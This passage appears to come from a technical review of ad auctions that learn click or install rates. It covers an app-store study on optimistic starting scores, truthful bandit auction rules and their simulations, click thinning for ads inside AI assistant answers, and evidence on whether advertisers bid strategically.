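Rashid and colleagues assume that advertisers maximise their profit in the current auction only. This makes honest bidding optimal, so an advertiser's average bid on a keyword can be taken as its value per install. They estimate install rates from six months of data and then replay one week of auctions on 1,800 keywords (5.18 million showings) with different starting means for new ads. The install rates for individual ads are rough because a fifth of new ads had fewer than 100 showings, and at the median rate 100 showings bring 0.13 installs on average. Totals over thousands of ads should be more reliable.

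The table gives approximate results in millions, after the researchers rescaled the money for confidentiality. The last column is the difference between the other two.

| Starting mean for new ads | Total value of installs | Platform revenue | Left to advertisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (best for welfare) | 3.8 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| 10% (best for revenue) | 3.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

Raising the starting mean from 0.2% to 10% increases revenue by 32%, lowers welfare by about 5%, and reduces advertisers' total profit by roughly a sixth. The starting mean that maximises revenue is the highest that the main analysis covers, and it is also the one the store used.

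### Why exploration raises payments

In an auction, unlike in an ordinary bandit problem, the winner's payment depends on the runner-up's score. Suppose an established app bids 10 per install and has an install rate of 2%, for a score of 0.20, and its closest established rival scores 0.05. The winner pays $0.05/0.02 = 2.50$ per install. Then a new app arrives that bids 1.50. If the mean of its estimated install rate starts at 0.2%, it scores about 0.003 and the winner's payment stays the same. If the mean starts at 10%, the new app scores about 0.15 and the winner pays 7.50.

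The same app wins in both cases, so welfare is unchanged. But scores are random draws, so the new app sometimes wins, and the showing is then mostly wasted. These showings lower welfare and also correct the inflated score, because the store updates scores only for the ads it shows.

Rashid and colleagues call this a thickening of the market, and they measure thickness by the average ratio of the second-highest score to the highest. In their data this ratio was most often between 0.6 and 0.7. The revenue gain from high starting scores came mainly from auctions in which a new ad finished second, and it was largest on keywords with a dominant bidder. Choosing the starting mean separately for each keyword reduced the conflict between revenue and welfare. On the thinnest quarter of keywords, revenue could almost triple with a welfare loss of less than 1%.

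A UCB rule raised revenue further, by about 25%, and welfare slightly, when its margin was set so that new ads received 18% of showings, the same share as under Thompson sampling with a 10% mean. The extra revenue comes from the inflated scores of losing ads, an effect that Feng and colleagues had derived in theory.

So a platform can run a second-price auction exactly as announced and still move prices towards the winners' own bids by giving newcomers optimistic starting scores. Rashid and colleagues suggest that regulators consider requiring platforms to disclose enough about these scores to reveal the practice.

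### Truthful learning by type of user, in simulation

The app store's auction is truthful only for bidders who ignore future auctions. Abhishek and colleagues designed auctions meant to be ex-post truthful over a whole campaign. They assumed that an ad's CTR is a weighted sum of $d$ user features, with separate, unknown weights for each ad.

Their first rule, ELinUCB-SB, extends NewCB to user features, and the ads take turns in batches of rounds. When a dropped ad's turn comes up, the auctioneer shows the remaining ad with the highest bid times predicted CTR for the current user, instead of the first in a fixed order. The auctioneer again uses random rebates to set the payments.

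As in NewCB, a dropped ad never returns, which here makes the regret linear in the worst case. Suppose two advertisers both bid 1. Ad 1 has a CTR of 10% for nine users in ten and 2% for the rest, while ad 2 has a CTR of 5% for everyone. The rule eventually keeps only ad 1 and from then on loses 0.03 on one user in ten, or 3,000 per million rounds. The second rule, SupLinUCB-S, avoids this by comparing the ads again for each user, and it has the $\sqrt{T}$ regret bound given earlier.

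The simulations used seven ads, 256 user profiles with four features, and a million rounds, repeated 40 times. The baseline was a test-first auction that Gatti, Lazaric and Trovò published in 2012. Both new rules had far lower regret than the baseline. ELinUCB-SB, the rule with linear worst-case regret, had about a fifth of the regret of SupLinUCB-S.

The setup helps to explain this. The baseline's formula gives more than a million test rounds with eight ads, so with seven it presumably spent most of the campaign on tests. The user features and ad weights were random lists of non-negative numbers scaled to length 1, which gives CTRs of around 75% and therefore plentiful clicks. The ads also differed much more in value than in CTR, so the same ad was often best for nearly every user, and dropping the others did little harm. Real CTRs of a percent or two would slow the learning, and more varied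 user tastes would bring results closer to the worst case.

SupLinUCB-S is also less certain to be truthful than ELinUCB-SB. Abhishek and colleagues prove that ELinUCB-SB is monotone and say the proof for SupLinUCB-S is similar, without giving it. But in SupLinUCB-S an ad that drops out for one user returns for the next, so bids affect how much the auctioneer learns about each ad. Chen and colleagues found the same difficulty in the 2026 auction for language-model providers.

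### Ads inside the answers of AI assistants

AI assistants have begun to place ads within their answers, where an ad's CTR depends on the passage around it. *Truthful by Omission* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that users read from top to bottom and stop at their first click, so early ads take clicks from later ones. Raising a bid can then lower an ad's click probability. In one example, an advertiser raises its bid from 1.07 to 1.08, which changes the other ad shown with its own. The new ad appears above the advertiser's, whose click probability falls from 80% to 56%. No payments can make an allocation rule truthful if a higher bid can reduce the bidder's click probability in this way.

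Their remedy, *click thinning*, leaves ads out at random. Take a selected set of ads in reading order, and let $p_r$ be the probability that a reader who reaches ad $r$ clicks on it. The platform shows ad $r$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + p_r + p_{r+1} + \dots + p_k},$$

where $k$ is the last ad. Each ad then gets a click with probability $p_r/(1 + p_1 + \dots + p_k)$, wherever it stands. With two ads and $p_1 = p_2 = 0.5$, the platform shows the first half the time and the second two-thirds of the time. The first gets a click with probability $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. A reader passes it without clicking with probability 0.75, so the second gets $0.75 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.5 = 0.25$.

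The lottery for each possible set of ads is thus fixed before anyone bids, and the platform picks the set with the highest reported value. This is an MIDR rule, so VCG payments make honest bidding optimal on average. If both advertisers bid 1, either alone would produce a value of 1/3, and each gets a value of 1/4 when both are selected. Each therefore pays $1/3 - 1/4 = 1/12$ on average, which the platform collects by charging 1/3 per click.

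Liu and colleagues prove that welfare is at least half of what the platform could achieve if it knew all values and could also reorder the passages. A refined version omits fewer ads. In 96 small synthetic auctions with room for two or four ads, its welfare averaged 89% to 96% of that maximum, depending on the setting, and the lowest result was 64%.

The lotteries, the choice of ads and the charges all take the probabilities $p_r$ as known, which sets aside both halves of the obstacle. Liu and colleagues show that if every $p_r$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, at most $K$ ads appear and no value exceeds $V$, an advertiser gains at most $2VK\varepsilon$ per answer by lying. With four ads and errors of one percentage point, that is $0.08V$. An ad with a 2% CTR can earn at most $0.02V$ per answer, so the bound is no reassurance for ordinary ads.

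The bound also assumes the errors are fixed. If the platform updated its estimates from observed clicks, bids would determine which ads it learned about, and the lotteries for later answers would no longer be independent of earlier bids. Liu and colleagues leave learning to future work.

### Do bidders exploit the learning?

The app-store data contain the best evidence on whether an established advertiser could gain by deliberately losing to an overrated newcomer, as in the running-estimates example. Rashid and colleagues estimate that at the median keyword, losing once to a new ad lowers the advertiser's expected price in the next auction by 2.7%. If the advertiser's usual profit is about half the price, it recovers the profit it gave up after about 19 auctions. A new strong rival appears about every 70 auctions, so a patient advertiser would gain.

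Few advertisers seem to bid with future auctions in mind. Established advertisers did not lower their bids after a newcomer pushed up their costs. When Rashid and colleagues fitted a model of forward-looking bidding to the leading advertiser on each keyword, 93.6% of these advertisers behaved as if only the current auction mattered. Another 3.7%, who accounted for about 6% of revenue, appeared to plan far ahead. In simulations where every leading advertiser was fully patient, revenue still rose with the starting score, but at the highest score tested it was about 9% lower than with short-sighted bidders.

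The advertisers may have bid short-sightedly more because they lacked information than because they lacked an incentive to plan ahead, since the manoeuvre requires an advertiser to know that the runner-up is an untested newcomer. They also managed their budgets by hand, so the study does not cover the automatic bidding software used on many other platforms. The replays keep the set of bidders fixed, so they cannot show whether generous starting scores would attract more newcomers.

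Other work assumes how advertisers bid. The simulations by Abhishek and colleagues have every advertiser bid honestly. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), which studies a working ad-placement system, assumes that the most active advertisers have tried small changes to their bids and kept the best. Small changes would not uncover a strategy that requires an advertiser to lose auctions outright for a while. Rashid and colleagues propose large randomised experiments on live platforms, which could vary how much a platform explores and record how advertisers respond.
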